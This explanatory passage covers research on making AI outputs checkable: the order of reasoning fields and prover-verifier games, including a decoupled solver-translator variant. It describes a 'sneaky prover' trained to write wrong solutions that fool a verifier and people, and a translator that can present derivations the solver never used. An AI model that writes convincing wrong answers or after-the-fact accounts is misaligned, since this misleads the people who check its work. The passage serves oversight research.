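A compromise, used in *Prove What You Can*, is to put a little free reasoning before each entry instead of putting it all before the whole record. This keeps each claim close to the reasoning that led to it. The order of the fields can matter a great deal. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports that adding a free-text reasoning field before the label raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a classification task by 14.6 points with its built-in reasoning off and by 17.5 points with it on. The gain with built-in reasoning on suggests that reasoning inside the record does more than substitute for thinking beforehand.

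### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check, without prescribing a layout. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. Their method has two stages, which repeat over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
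2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

In each new round, the verifier also trains on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones. Ideally, the game ends with two properties. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x:

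- Completeness: the helpful prover's solution is right, and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: if a solution from any prover of the same kind is wrong, v(x, z) = 0.

The researchers first trained a prover only to get right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After training with the game, the helpful prover was substantially more accurate than before, and its solutions ended up as easy to judge as they had been at the start. But it was still less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, at 60% against 80% according to a later paper. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

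The game also trained a sneaky prover whose errors people got worse at spotting from round to round, although the test that showed this was a pilot with flaws in its design.

In the later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that the loss arises because completeness, as defined above, requires one model to be both right and convincing. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the reasoning from the proof. Kim and Lee train a solver only for right answers and then keep it fixed. They train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer.

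On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The separation therefore removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but this comparison may overstate the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

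The models were also small and old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion), and no human tried to check the translations. Kim and Lee observed only that the text became shorter and more structured.

Separating the solver from the translator brings back the problem of an account written after the fact, now by a different model. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, but nothing requires it to follow the solver's steps, so it can present a clean derivation that the solver never used. A reader can still accept the answer if the derivation is valid, but the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator's task was to write those up too.
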